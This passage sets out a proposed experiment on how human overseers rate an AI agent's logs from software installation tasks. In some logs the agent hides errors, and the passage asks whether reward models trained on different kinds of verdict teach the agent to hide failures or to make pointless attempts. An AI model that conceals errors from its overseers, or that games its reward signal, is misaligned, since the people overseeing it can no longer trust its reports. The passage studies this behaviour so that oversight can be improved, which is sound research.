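Nobody has yet run the following proposed test. It has three groups, like the experiment with bags of balls by Aina and colleagues, but the participants judge an AI's behaviour.

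The experimenters would set up several hundred installation tasks and record everything the AI did. In some, the software cannot run and the AI does not try. In others, the AI fails and either shows the error or hides it. The experimenters arrange these outcomes themselves, so they know the true state of every episode. They would then divide overseers at random:

- The unconditional group sees each log and gives one score.
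- The conditional group sees the same logs and scores each possible case, including a visible error as an imagined case.
- The informed group sees the logs and the command histories, then gives one score.

An earlier calculation suggests that each group needs about 63 people to detect a one-point difference. Some people in each group should judge the same episodes again a few weeks later, because the informed verdicts are a poor standard if they are not stable.

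**Agreement with informed verdicts.** For each episode, the experimenters would compare both the conditional verdict for the true case and the unconditional verdict with the informed group's average. The average size of the gap is a misleading measure here because it can favor overseers who ignore hidden errors. Suppose 10% of empty logs hide an error, and informed overseers score these −5 and the rest 0. An overseer who correctly scores every empty log −0.5 has an average gap of 0.9, while one who ignores hidden errors and always answers 0 has an average gap of 0.5.

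Squaring the gaps before averaging them corrects this. The careful overseer then gets 2.25 and the careless one 2.5. A conditional group that imagined hidden errors too mildly, and scored them −2.5, would get 0.625, which is still much closer to the informed group than either of the others. The experimenters should also report each case separately, because a large gap on a rare case barely affects the average. They should split the informed group in half and compare the halves, since no method can be expected to agree with informed overseers better than they agree among themselves.

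The experimenters would time each verdict and also time engineers working out the true case from the command history. The true case is already known in the test, so leaving out the engineers' time would understate how long conditional verdicts take to use.

**Behaviour after training.** The experimenters would train three copies of the same model, each on the verdicts of one group. All three reward models should receive the full command history. Otherwise, the conditional group might do better because its reward model had extra information rather than because of the question its overseers answered. The experimenters would then count how often each copy hides errors or makes pointless attempts on new tasks, and have a fresh group of informed overseers score its behaviour. They should measure this throughout training, because in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues the model trained on single-answer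 verdicts improved before it got worse.

Conditional verdicts would also look better than they should if the experimenters always knew the true case. The experimenters could therefore train more copies of the AI after deliberately mislabelling, as hidden errors, some episodes in which the AI did not try. With verdicts of −5, −1 and 0, mislabelling 10% of these episodes should do little harm, while mislabelling 30% should teach the AI to make pointless attempts. If the AI made such attempts even at 10%, the most likely explanation would be that real overseers' scores are further apart than the illustrative ones. The comparison with the informed group would show whether imagining the cases had caused the wider spread.
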